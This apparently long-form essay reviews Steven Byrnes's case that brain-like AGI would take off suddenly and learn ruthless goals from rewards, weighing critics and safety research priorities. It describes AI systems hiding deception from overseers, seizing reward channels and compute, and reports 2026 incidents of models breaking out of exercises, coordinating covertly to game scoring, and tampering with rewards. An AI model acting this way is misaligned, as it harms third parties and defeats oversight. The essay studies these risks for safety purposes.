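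Byrnes finds it "insane" that so many people think AGI must either come from language models within a couple of years or be stupid hype. People routinely plan 25 years ahead when they save for retirement, build infrastructure or try to limit climate change. He estimates that if AGI were 25 years away, it would still be more likely to kill him than all other causes combined. That comparison depends on his very high estimate of the danger, but planning for AGI would make sense even if the danger were a small fraction of that.

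### Why Byrnes expects a sudden takeoff

Byrnes also thinks a new paradigm would give almost no warning, because it would seem irrelevant to AGI until shortly before it produced superintelligence. To seem relevant, it would have to do something impressive that language models can't, such as contributing to AI research in a new way or opening up a huge market. Until then, he expects it to be like probabilistic programming today, a technique that most people in AI ignore, though it has enthusiastic supporters and a few commercial uses.

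He guesses that once the new paradigm seems relevant, superintelligence will take another 0 to 30 person-years of research and 0 to 2 years of calendar time. A team of 15 people can do 30 person-years of work in two years. By his account, *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same gap. At the low end of his range, a single training run would reach both apparent relevance and superintelligence, perhaps in the same week.

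Byrnes's main reason is that language models learn by imitation, which makes them useful early, whereas a brain-like AI would learn from scratch. Like AlphaZero, it would start out knowing nothing, and it would have to learn to understand language and ideas. For most of that time, language models would be better at anything useful it could do. Byrnes can't think of any obstacle that would stop the AI between human level and superintelligence but not earlier.

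Developers could improve a human-level AI much further by making it larger, running it faster and giving it more curiosity than people have. They could also copy it and let the copies share what they learned. Byrnes compares the result to a million very fast, telepathic copies of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has long argued that takeoff will be gradual. Byrnes considers an objection in Christiano's style: developers would enlarge, speed up and copy the AI before it reached human level, to make up for its weaknesses, so there would be less left to gain afterwards. Byrnes replies that something would still have to hold the AI below superintelligence for years while letting it do impressive things, and he can't see what that would be. If researchers got stuck on a detail, they could look for the answer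 in some 100,000 papers about the brain, which would be much easier to use once they understood roughly how the brain works.

He does not expect training to cause much delay either. He thinks it would take only a couple of weeks, because computers are faster than brains and many copies can learn in parallel.

Other forecasts of a sudden takeoff depend on AI improving itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom summed up the general idea in 2014 with a rough formula:

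rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. In *AI 2027*, recalcitrance is high and rising, but AIs doing AI research supply effort that grows even faster. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low once people have the right paradigm, so ordinary human effort would be enough for a sudden takeoff. The AI might later improve itself, but he thinks an AI that was excellent at AI research would already be excellent at nearly everything else, so the critical step would be over by then.

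Byrnes doubts that anyone would make much use of the new AI before it became superintelligent. If training is as cheap as he expects, developers won't need early revenue to pay for it. Instead of spending months turning the current version into a product, an engineer could use that time to make a far better version. Some developers might also hesitate to deploy it because of safety, or because an AI that works like a brain might be conscious. Superintelligence could therefore appear in a world with better chips and cheaper chatbots, but otherwise much like today's. Developers could choose to go slowly, but only if one group had a big lead and kept its method secret. He thinks this would realistically gain months, not years.

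### How one system could gain decisive power

An AI has a decisive strategic advantage if it could defeat or take over all its competitors whenever it chose to. Byrnes would like to prevent any AI from gaining that advantage, but he doesn't see how anyone could.

Byrnes draws on what Yudkowsky and Christiano call "free energy", opportunities to gain power that nobody has taken yet. Examples include computers that nobody has hacked or secured, profitable deals that nobody has noticed, and people whom nobody has manipulated or taught to resist manipulation. Christiano has suggested that well-aligned AIs could use up these opportunities before a hostile one arrives. Byrnes answers that weaker AIs can use only the opportunities within their ability, and that a superintelligence could still outbid or crush mediocre AGIs even if they had been spread around the world for five years.

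Byrnes thinks that dividing the rise in AI capability into three or even five stages would not help, because at least one stage would be so big that the first AI to reach it could overwhelm everything that came before. That AI could also extend its lead by stealing chips to run more copies of itself, which could then steal more chips. He thinks it could soon manage without people, since he expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level AIs. Even a benevolent AI that secured every data centre on Earth and then deleted itself would first have held decisive power.

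This argument depends on the first system's lead over the second, as well as on how quickly the first improves. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once they knew the method, and that training would take only a couple of weeks. If the method leaked, the first system might have serious rivals within a month or two. It would then have to gain control of chips, money or weapons very quickly, or sabotage the others. If the method stayed secret, the first system would have much longer. So a sudden takeoff could produce either a single winner or several superintelligences in quick succession. Byrnes thinks both outcomes look bad and takes no position on which is worse.

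### The case for a gradual takeoff

The most detailed reply to *Foom & Doom 1* is a long comment, probably by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The critic agrees that a new paradigm could leave humans far behind, but expects weaker and less efficient versions of it to come first. An early version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime to match top experts, though it would already be better than people at some specific tasks. Companies would find it useful enough to run on huge clusters of chips, and improving its efficiency would take time. The critic predicts that someone will automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

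Combining an early version of this kind of AI with a language model, or giving it more imitation learning than a brain gets, would make it useful sooner and at a lower level of ability, so progress might speed up without a sudden jump. The critic also doubts that a simple idea is necessarily quick to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but getting from that core to the models people use took many years of research.

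Byrnes uses AlphaZero as an example of a learner that needs a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it. The critic tried to measure how much more, using standard deviations (SD) of skill, where one SD is roughly how far a typical player is from the average. Among 100,000 to a million Go players, a skilled one might be 2 SD above the median and the best about 4.5 SD above it. The critic counts 7.5 SD as strongly superhuman. AlphaZero seems to gain 2 to 4 SD for every tenfold increase in computation, so going from 2 SD to 7.5 SD would take roughly 30 to 300 times more computation.

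These figures are rough. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, the closely related program AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat better than the best, while its total computation grew less than threefold. The critic warns that comparisons within a single run can make progress look misleadingly fast. For AI in general, the critic expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations (SD) per tenfold increase in computation around the level of the best humans. At that rate, covering the same 5.5 SD would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation.

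How much this would slow developers down depends on what it costs to reach human level. The computation Byrnes estimates is needed would cost about $13,000 at 2025 prices. The next step would take three hundred times as much, or about $4 million, which thousands of companies could afford immediately. If reaching human level instead costs $13 million, as much as training GPT-4 would at those prices, the next step would cost about $4 billion, which few organisations could afford. At the critic's slower rate of progress, the next step would cost roughly $500 million in the first case and $500 billion in the second. The evidence from AlphaZero is therefore a strong argument for a gradual takeoff only if Byrnes has greatly underestimated the computation or if progress is much slower than it was in Go.

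In reply, Byrnes argued that imitation would hinder a brain-like AI. He imagines a clever person, Alice, with a module in her brain that makes her repeat what she has heard Bob say in similar situations. He thinks she would learn less, because when she didn't understand Bob she would copy him instead of asking what he meant. So he expects an AI that mixes in imitation to be no better than a language model, and his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years starts only when the new paradigm does something language models can't. The critic answered that people do learn from imitation, and that language models trained on miscellaneous code get better at many other things. An AI might also use human examples in ways a brain can't.

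Byrnes also compared language models to pre-AlphaGo Go programs, which played well but not as well as the best humans. The critic pointed out that this analogy implies a very different scenario from Byrnes's. If the analogy held, language models would automate a large share of human work, and a new paradigm would then need a year or two and vast computing power to beat the best people.

The critic is right that Byrnes gives little reason for a number as low as 30 person-years. Early versions of most technologies work badly, and people use them anyway if they are good for something. Another commenter suggested that an AI with only some of the brain's tricks might be as capable as an unskilled worker, or might be an AGI but extremely expensive to run. Byrnes thinks an AI with important parts missing would not impress anyone. That may be true of a few parts, but he needs it to be true of almost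 everything that remains to be discovered.

The rapid progress of language models since 2025 also makes the short gap he predicts more likely. The more language models can do, the longer a new paradigm will look irrelevant beside them, and the closer it will be to superintelligence when it first does something they can't. But this progress also means that people would probably already be using powerful AI when the new AI arrived, which could help them study the new AI and defend against it.

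A takeoff lasting several years seems more likely than one lasting weeks, because developers have strong reasons to use early versions and to combine them with whatever already works. But nobody has seen this technology yet. The critic calls it possible, though unlikely, that the rest of the work would go quickly once people understood the brain in outline. Byrnes's scenario becomes much more plausible if learning from scratch takes few resources and combining such systems with language models proves useless.

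### What extra years could buy

In the invented example, the sceptic faces a risk as low as the believer's only if the risk from a new paradigm falls from 60% to 30%. People could use the extra years to reduce that risk, but it doesn't fall just because time passes.

Byrnes wants AGI to come later because, as he wrote in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, people were making slow but steady progress on getting ready and were still extremely unprepared. If takeoff is sudden, most of the research has to happen beforehand. He expects that by the time a new-paradigm AI could help much with alignment, it could very easily invent superintelligence, because that would take only a bit more trial and error, while alignment would still need new ideas. So he wants researchers to work out how to align such an AI, and how to test it in isolation, while the paradigm still looks like a toy. They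 can't experiment on a system nobody has built, but if it will be brain-like, they can already study brains.

Language models could make those years more productive than he expects, because they could probably help with alignment theory. They could also help the people trying to build the new paradigm, so the benefit depends on which group makes better use of them.

Governments could spend the time training experts, agreeing on rules with one another and practising for emergencies. How much this would help depends on which side is right about takeoff. If developing the new paradigm takes several years in large data centres, officials who already watch the biggest AI companies would have a good chance of seeing it coming. If a small group needs only ten or so chips, officials might not know the project existed.

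Public understanding could get worse during a long wait. Byrnes imagines campaigners defending their focus on language models by saying that people had warned about AGI since Alan Turing, but hardly anyone listened until they could see language models for themselves. If those models never become AGI, many people may decide that the warnings were hype. If a new paradigm then arrived ten years later, the public could be more complacent than it is today, unless people had learned in the meantime that the danger never depended on language models.

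A later arrival could also make takeoff faster. Chips are getting cheaper and more numerous, so many more groups could afford to train a new kind of AI in 2045 than in 2030. The AI could also run many more copies of itself as soon as it existed. Byrnes still thinks later is better, and this seems right on balance. Nobody yet knows how to make such an AI safe, and cheap chips would be much less of a problem if researchers learned how before it arrived.

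## Why brain-like AI could be harder to align

Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to be more dangerous than a language model because the two would get their goals in different ways. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he says that when a language model produces an output that is one step of a skilful plan, the reason is nearly always that a person would write the same thing in similar circumstances. A brain-like AGI would produce the output because it wanted to carry out the plan, and it would want that because of its past rewards.

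### How each kind of AI would get its goals

Pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. A model that learns to expect the letter "a" at some point in a text will also write "a" there. Byrnes calls this a "magical transmutation", because nothing like it happens in people. People predict someone else's speech as sounds, but they speak by sending commands to the throat and mouth, and the brain has no simple way to translate one into the other. People imitate one another only when they want to. A teenager may take up skateboarding because someone she admires does it, or avoid it because someone she despises does.

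A language model therefore picks up human habits and desires along with human skills. When people write kindly, it is rarely part of a plan to harm the reader, so the same is true when a pretrained model writes kindly.

A brain-like AGI would learn only facts from watching people. If it saw a man queue for ice cream, it would learn what he wanted and what happens to people who queue, but it would not start wanting to queue or wanting him to get his ice cream. Understanding people would not make it care about them, just as a hunter can understand an animal well and still kill it.

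Byrnes expects such an AI to have a model of the world, which predicts what a plan would lead to, and a "critic", which estimates how good that would be. The AI acts on the plans that the critic rates highly. A reward function then scores what happened, and each score corrects the critic. Learning that the capital of Uganda is Kampala changes a person's model of the world but not her desires, whereas trying a new hobby and enjoying it gives her a new desire. In people, the hypothalamus and brainstem provide most of the reward function, making food pleasant to a hungry person and injuries painful. Programmers would have to write the AGI's reward function, and Byrnes claims that nobody knows how to write one that would keep the AGI from trying to kill everyone.

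He generalizes the argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). He sees only two ways for an AI to achieve something as hard as running a company for years or founding a new science. It could imitate people who do such things, or it could have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them, which he calls consequentialism. A search that considers any available means is ruthless by default. If the AI's goal is for people to be happy, it may find that drugging them works best, and if its programmers punish lying, it may learn to avoid getting caught. Researchers saw harmless versions of this long before ChatGPT, such as a Tetris-playing program that paused the game forever to avoid losing.

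Byrnes applies the argument to language models too. He thinks they will never reach superintelligence if they keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, and that another kind of AI will reach it instead. If someone takes them far beyond human knowledge, he thinks it will be by making them consequentialist, which would remove the protection that imitation gave them. So he expects superintelligence to be ruthless either way, unless researchers discover how to prevent it.

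But searching for the best means to an end is ruthless only if the end leaves out things that people care about. An AI that wanted people to be happy, free and well informed would look for plans that achieved all three. The argument therefore depends on how hard it is to give an AI the right desires through rewards.

### Cohen and Hutter's case for imitation

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, who study idealised AI mathematically, also think that imitation is safer than learning from rewards. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), written with Michael Osborne, they imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to an AI as its reward. What the box displays and what the camera sees explain the AI's rewards equally well. To find out which explanation is right, the AI could put a piece of paper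 with a higher number in front of the camera. It would learn that its reward depends on what the camera sees, which would give it a reason to take control of the camera and stop anyone from interfering.

This argument depends on the AI being able to think of both explanations, seeing the value of an easy experiment, and having no strong bias from training towards the explanation its designers intended. It also depends on the premise that a sufficiently advanced AI would win a struggle with people if winning were possible. A critic could reject any of these premises, but the one about bias is the most doubtful, because designers could try to build such a bias in.

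An AI that only imitates has no reward to seize. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda studied an idealised imitator that considers many possible models of the person it is copying. When the plausible models disagree about what the person would do, the imitator may ask the person instead of acting. The researchers proved that if an event would have been sufficiently unlikely with the person in charge, its probability with the imitator in charge also stays below a calculable limit. The imitator needs to ask less and less often as it learns.

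The theorem assumes that one of the models the imitator considers is correct and that the person is available to answer. Concluding that the imitator is safe also requires assuming that the person would have been very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Cohen and Hutter defend a broader, less formal claim in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), replying to six arguments that an advanced imitator could cause human extinction. In most of those arguments, some part of the imitator acquires its own aims and takes over the imitator's behaviour, which Cohen and Hutter consider implausible.

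Real language models don't meet the theorem's conditions. They are trained to imitate millions of writers, including novelists writing as murderers, and can't query any of them about what they would do next. Training finds an approximate imitator, not a correct model of each writer. Developers then train the imitator with rewards, which the theorem doesn't cover. Cohen and Hutter's work is therefore good support for Byrnes's view that imitation is safer than reward, but it gives little reason to trust any model that companies sell.

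### Steering too closely and stopping too soon

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes two ways rewards could give a brain-like AGI the wrong desires. He compares the AGI to a boat and the reward function to a radio beacon on jagged rocks. Programmers can steer towards the beacon until the boat hits the rocks, or stop steering at some point and let it drift.

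As training continues, the AGI's desires match the reward function more and more closely, including its flaws in cases that the programmers did not think about. For example, if part of the reward comes from people giving positive feedback, the AGI could get more reward by forcing people to give that feedback, such as by kidnapping their families.

Companies already train language models on human feedback, and this has not caused a catastrophe. Byrnes thinks this works because the training is gentle. Developers penalise the model for moving too far from its pretrained behaviour, so the feedback only selects among habits the model already has. Without the penalty, the model produces nonsense that happens to score well, such as the word "bean" repeated. Gentle training therefore makes a language model more useful as well as safer. A brain-like AGI would have to learn all its skills through rewards,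 so gentle training would leave it unable to do much.

He also doubts that better examples of good and bad behaviour would solve the problem. A system that scores what an AGI visibly does can't distinguish an AGI that avoids bad behaviour from one that avoids getting caught.

If programmers stop steering, the AGI keeps whatever desires it has at that point. The programmers might first find the AGI's concept of "human flourishing", make it extremely desirable, and prevent later rewards from weakening that desire. But such concepts are loose bundles of associations that change as the AGI learns. For example, an AGI that wants to be helpful might realise that it could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith, which would fit some of what "helpful" means and clash with the rest. A person would think about it and consult their moral feelings, but an AGI that had only the concept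 would have no such feelings, so it might form a preference almost at random. It would keep facing even stranger choices as new technology appeared.

Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because "flourishing" is largely a synonym for "good". When they imagine an unfamiliar future and ask whether people in it are flourishing, they use their whole moral sense without noticing.

Byrnes expects an AGI to learn to exploit its reward before it learns to be honest, so programmers could not rely on stopping its training between the two. People show annoyance when they catch someone misleading them, so an AGI could easily learn to avoid getting caught. Honesty that nobody checks produces no such visible reaction. The AGI might also lock in its own desires before its programmers were ready, much as a person refuses to try cigarettes to avoid developing a desire for them.

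The argument that steering an AGI too closely would lead to catastrophe is much stronger than the argument that stopping too soon would. Byrnes admits that researchers disagree about how bad the outcome would be if an AGI's aims drifted. It might kill everyone, or it might make philosophical mistakes and produce a future that was good but could have been better. He leans towards the worse outcomes but calls this "a vibe", without much of a clear argument behind it.

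### What human kindness shows

Human brains learn from rewards, yet most people are not ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to the social drives that evolution built into the human reward function. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he says that because nearly everyone has these drives, people see callousness as an anomaly, when they should expect it from a mind without them. He suggests in *Social drives 1* (2025) that understanding how these drives work could provide tools for aligning AGI.

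He thinks two drives matter most for this purpose. "Sympathy Reward" makes people enjoy the thought that a friend is happy and dislike the thought that a friend is suffering. "Approval Reward" makes people enjoy the thought that those they admire think well of them. Over time, it also produces pride and a wish to be honest or helpful even when nobody is watching.

Byrnes shows how this differs from an ordinary reward function by imagining an all-powerful being who offers him a button. Pressing it would destroy a distant planet of billions of peaceful aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea, and nobody would ever know. He would refuse because the thought of the aliens suffering is unpleasant to him. An AGI whose rewards depended only on visible results would have no such aversion, and it would learn from experience that it can benefit from doing harm in secret. Byrnes concludes that a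 safe reward function must respond to the AGI's thoughts as well as its actions.

In 2025 he thought part of the explanation was that the brain sometimes stops updating its desires. It learns to recognise other people's feelings when people are present, and doesn't unlearn this when they are absent. He corrected himself in July 2026, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He now thinks the important factor in the alien case is that the reward responds to the right thing, the belief that the aliens are happy. Stopping the updates does not make anyone kind, and by itself it leads to things like phobias.

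In the notes, Byrnes considers what would happen if programmers gave both drives to a powerful AGI. He expects that sympathy alone would be disastrous, because the AGI might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval might prevent this by making the AGI proud of respecting what people want, but he worries that the combination could fail in several ways. The AGI might care about teddy bears, or fail to care about people. Its wish for everyone to feel pleasure might also override its respect for their choices, perhaps by leading it to change social norms gradually until nobody objected to the heroin.

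He spends longest on whether kindness depends on the possibility of getting caught. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed. A superintelligence might know that nobody could ever find out. But he readily annoys people by disagreeing with them in public when he is confident he is right, so he cares about more than their opinion of him. He concludes that an AI could have virtues that survive an extreme imbalance of power, but that they would not arise automatically.

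The AGI he would most like to build is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It would try to work out how the world could protect itself from other superintelligences, and tell people its conclusions whether they liked them or not. He would not train it mainly to win particular people's approval, since that would teach it to seem honest. He hopes that a strong dislike of confusion could grow into pride in being honest and clear, as he thinks it did in him. Between steering too closely and stopping too soon, he leans towards continuing to steer, because human desires also keep changing. He would rely on the AGI's foresight to preserve the values it considered important. He writes that he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but that everything else he can think of seems worse. The notes do not contain a reward function that a programmer could use.

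Human kindness shows that learning from rewards need not produce a ruthless mind. Byrnes agrees, which is one reason he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. Evolution could influence human behaviour only by producing drives that then shaped people's desires, while he expects programmers to write an AGI's drives directly. But the human example doesn't show that the same drives would work in a machine. People grow up in human bodies, at human speed, among others of similar power, and nobody has had as large an advantage over everyone else as a superintelligence would have.

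### Whether imitation and ruthlessness are the only options

A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* suggested that developers could instead build a very capable AI by letting a language model think for a long time and then training it on its best work, or by writing conventional software that calls on language models at many points. Byrnes mainly disputes that these approaches would work. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in that position invented writing, science and industry, but he thinks the models' mistakes would pile up until their work became nonsense, unless something selected the ideas that led to good results. He expects that this selection would make the models ruthless.

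The claim that there are only two options therefore depends largely on his beliefs about what language models can never do, most of which he has not defended in public. It also depends on the very high standard he sets, since an AI could be far more capable than any person at most work and still be unable to rebuild civilisation in a sealed box.

Another commenter expected something in between, an AI that pursues goals effectively but keeps a human-like character from its early training. The commenter thought that if developers kept training its character as it learned, the result would more likely than not be "nice AIs", but was less confident about superintelligence. Byrnes replied that as the AI learned more from experience, the influence of human text would shrink towards nothing. He argued that character training relies on that influence, because it works only when the model has learned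 from human writing that people who promise to be honest usually go on to be honest. A model that had moved far enough from human writing might no longer connect the two.

His own account of the brain suggests an answer. Most of what a person learns changes her beliefs but not her desires, so she can spend years developing a new branch of mathematics without becoming less honest. New learning would erode an AI's honesty only if dishonesty earned better rewards, or if training could not change the AI's beliefs without also changing its desires. The second is a danger for language models, which store beliefs and desires in the same weights. But developers can measure this problem as it happens, and the argument does not show that they could never correct it.

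The commenter who listed the other routes also raised a related objection, based on evolution. In the commenter's view, people became kind because others could see through anyone who was faking kindness, so the easiest way to seem like a good ally was to be one. Developers could put the same pressure on AI, with better tools than our ancestors had. They can read everything an AI writes, run the same situation many times with small changes, and look for signs of deception inside the network.

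Byrnes answered that most people find lying tiring because they feel bad about it, not because it is mentally difficult. Anyone can discuss a television character and the actor who plays her without mixing them up. A superintelligence could work out what its overseers hoped to see and do that whenever they might be watching. If they trained the AI until signs of deception disappeared, they might only have taught it to hide them.

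He also pointed out that evolution selected among reward functions, whereas AI developers normally write one and leave it fixed. Developers could instead train many small brain-like systems with different reward functions and keep the ones that turned out kind. This would be practical if training is as cheap as Byrnes expects. It would work only if developers could recognise real kindness, which should be easier in systems too weak to deceive them. They would still have to find out whether the kindness lasted as the systems became more capable.

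Other readers think that people learn much of their morality from culture. One commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* observed that for most of history, people lived alongside slaves and saw nothing wrong with slavery, so innate compassion can't explain why nearly everyone now condemns it. The commenter thought an AGI might also acquire good moral intuitions from what people have written. Byrnes replied that people absorb culture, especially from those they admire, because innate drives make them want to. He is probably right that reading about compassion would not be enough to make an AGI compassionate. But if he is, programmers may not need to specify every human value, only a drive that makes an AGI want to learn values from the right people.

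Developers could also try using trusted AIs to supervise a brain-like AGI. Byrnes thinks that today's language models are trustworthy enough for this but not competent enough, and that a weaker brain-like AGI would be no more trustworthy than the one it supervised. He adds that spot checks would not work on an AI that learns as it goes. If it had spent six months developing a strategy for a new company, a supervisor would need most of the same knowledge to judge a single decision. This is a real problem, but human boards and auditors face a milder version of it and still catch some frauds. Language models are also becoming more competent every year, which weakens his objection about their competence but doesn't show that they are trustworthy.

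### What the incidents of 2026 show

In Byrnes's simple picture, pretraining gives a language model a lot of sincere kindness, some incoherent or bad-tempered behaviour, and a little kindness that would turn into betrayal if the opportunity arose. Training on human feedback removes most of the bad temper but can't distinguish the two sorts of kindness. RLVR then rewards success by any means, so the share of ruthless behaviour grows. When he published this in June 2025, his main evidence was that heavy users found the newest models more inclined to lie and cheat.

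Much better evidence appeared a year later in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The model was given a fictional scenario and told it had no internet access, but it did have access because someone had set up the exercises incorrectly. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a real company's database.

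In its first account, in July, Anthropic treated the incidents mostly as operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. By September, the company had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the rest of the task were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Another model stopped when it realised its target was real, but it usually continued when researchers reran that part of the exercise.

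These models were reckless, but they were not the schemers Byrnes fears. They kept working on the exercise they had been given, and Anthropic found no sign that they hid their actions or had goals beyond the task. Such recklessness also seems rare. The company searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, though an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four.

OpenAI's agents behaved more worryingly. In a July evaluation, they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. Claude was reckless in pursuit of its task,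 but these agents were interested in the scoring itself, which makes them more like the AI that covers the camera with a higher number.

Neither investigation shows that reinforcement learning caused this behaviour. The models might have learned some of it from people, who also explain away evidence when they badly want to finish something. Human writing describes many hackers who ignore the rules, and a model that has read that it is in an exercise may imitate a person who believes that.

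The best evidence about the cause comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Researchers gave a Claude model further reinforcement learning on 80 real training tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, it then broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It also gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of the company's public models.

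Because the researchers compared the model with an earlier version of itself, the experiment is strong evidence that rewards can quickly undo the good behaviour a model learned from people. But they chose the 80 tasks because they were flawed, whereas ordinary training includes flawed tasks by accident. When the company reviewed its training tasks in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems, including opportunities to cheat, and removed those tasks until they were fixed.

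Other results count against the idea that any reinforcement learning makes a model more ruthless. Anthropic found that biased reasoning did not become more common during its training runs, and that adding training tasks aimed at good behaviour reduced it. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly writing that the situation was simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave in a real one.

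Byrnes wrote in 2025 that RLVR might have an "exchange rate", meaning that each gain in competence would also make a model more ruthless, and that he did not know whether this increase in ruthlessness could be reduced to zero. The results of 2026 suggest that the increase depends heavily on how easy the training tasks are to cheat on, and that even a fairly small number of easily cheated tasks can make it large. They don't show that reinforcement learning on well-designed tasks has the same effect. Still, his remark that language models are "basically fine" was too generous, at least for models working for many hours with little supervision.

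These incidents are much weaker evidence about brain-like AGI, because every model involved was pretrained on human text. Their behavior, whether restrained or reckless, doesn't show what goals an AI trained only on rewards would have. Byrnes has said he would "definitely" be confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained an AI from scratch with RLVR alone, and got one that wasn't ruthless.

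## Which safety research the view favours

Most AI safety research is about language models. If AGI turns out to be a different kind of AI, that research will help only where it doesn't depend on how language models work. The table gives a rough idea of how useful eight kinds of research would be for a brain-like AGI.

| Kind of research | Use for brain-like AGI |
|---|---|
| Reading chains of thought | Very little |
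| Capability tests | Little |
| AI-assisted alignment research | Little, apart from help by language models |
| Interpretability | Some |
| Secure test procedures | A lot |
| General theory of agents | Possibly a lot |
| Study of human social drives | A lot |
| Reward-function design | A lot |

### Research on today's models

Language models reason in readable text because they learned from human writing. A brain-like AGI would do most of its thinking without words, as people do. It might talk to itself, but its developers couldn't assume that the words contained the important steps. Methods that search a model's written reasoning for plans to cheat would therefore be of little use.

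Capability tests, which check whether a model can do something dangerous such as help to make a weapon, have a different problem. Their results stay valid only as long as the model doesn't change. *Foom & Doom 1* points out that a brain-like AGI would keep learning, so it could fail a test and work out the answer later. Testers would have to repeat the tests constantly or measure how fast the AI learns. Developers of language models will face the same problem if they let the weights change after release, so the problem is worth working on now.

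Many safety researchers hope that AI will do much of the alignment research. Byrnes is happy to take help from language models but doesn't trust a brain-like AGI with the job. He argues that an unaligned AGI would not care about solving the problem, and at best would try to impress the people reading its answers. Impressing them would not be hard, because alignment experts disagree all the time, so many of them must already find wrong ideas convincing.

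The plan he now dislikes least is to build an AGI that loves working out the truth and tells people what it finds. He explains in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that people would have to solve most of the alignment problem before they built this AGI, which would then work mainly on how to protect the world from other superintelligences. The plan would therefore save human alignment researchers very little work, even though it looks like a change of mind.

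Interpretability research tries to find out what a network's internal numbers represent. We would learn little about a brain-like AGI from a map of the concepts inside Claude, but the methods for making such maps might still work. Byrnes has plans that could use them. One is to find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside an AGI and make the AGI want it. Another is to give the AGI rewards that depend on what it thinks people feel, and he leans towards using interpretability to find the concepts this requires. However, any map would go out of date as the AGI learned, and an AGI rewarded for what the map showed might learn to make the map misleading.

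Of the kinds of safety research, work on secure test procedures depends least on how an AI learns. For any kind of AI, developers need isolated computers, limits on what the AI can send out and a reliable way to stop it. The break-ins of 2026 happened partly because someone had connected a supposedly offline exercise to the internet, so better procedures would already help. Byrnes wants these procedures ready before a new paradigm looks important, because he expects a sudden takeoff. They would also have to be cheap and public, since a small group with ten chips won't have a large company's security staff.

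### Designing rewards

Byrnes most wants more work on what to reward an AI for. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he says that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning probably spends a few paragraphs on how to choose the reward and the rest on how to get as much of it as possible. A tiny change to the reward can completely change the result. For example, AlphaZero would become superhuman at losing Othello if programmers rewarded it for losing instead of winning.

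He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience. Researchers who connect brains with AI mostly study the parts of the brain that learn, such as the cortex, and pay little attention to the parts that supply the reward. He considers the proposals of LeCun, Jeff Hawkins, and Sutton and David Silver cursory and flawed, but credits them for proposing something, since most researchers in the area have not.

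Reward design has received some attention. Since about 2000, researchers have worked on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what people want from what they do. But a commenter on Byrnes's post thought that no real field of reward design existed, even for language models. Companies often train a language model with rewards from another model, which judges whether the first model's answers follow written principles. Most alignment researchers study the effects of the few existing schemes instead of trying new ones.

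If reinforcement learning becomes a bigger part of training language models, research on reward design will be useful whichever kind of AI reaches AGI, so it is a good choice for someone who is unsure. The results may not transfer completely, because rewards for a language model mostly select among habits it learned from people, and a brain-like AGI would have no such habits.

In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes explains how he expects his work to matter. He imagines that researchers close to building brain-like AGI will have a place in their program labelled "reward function" and won't know what to put there. At first they will try obvious rewards, switch the AI off when it misbehaves and try again. Once the AI is too capable for that to be safe, he hopes they will look for published answers and find some. His goal for 2026 was to make progress towards either program outlines for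 rewards and training environments, with ways to test them in advance, or a proof that no solution exists.

He had found this much harder than neuroscience, and compared his work in 2025 to wading through waist-deep mud. He thinks both of his plans have severe problems that may have no solution. In July 2026 he chose human personality as his likely next subject. People differ in how honest they are and how much they respect others' wishes, and genes account for a big part of the difference. If he understood how innate drives of different strengths produce different adults, he might know which drives to give an AGI.

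Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses this approach. It adopts his division of the brain into a part that learns and a mostly hardwired part that steers the learning, and predicts that some of the most relevant insights about alignment will come from studying how the second part trains the first. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI doesn't need human-like motives, only ones that produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets.

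If that is right, an AI that always refused to seize power would be safe even if its reasons were strange to us. Byrnes is uneasy about relying on a kind of motivation that no agent has ever had. But human drives are also untested in an agent with a superintelligence's power, so they are more useful as a source of ideas than as evidence that an AI would be safe.

### General theories of agents

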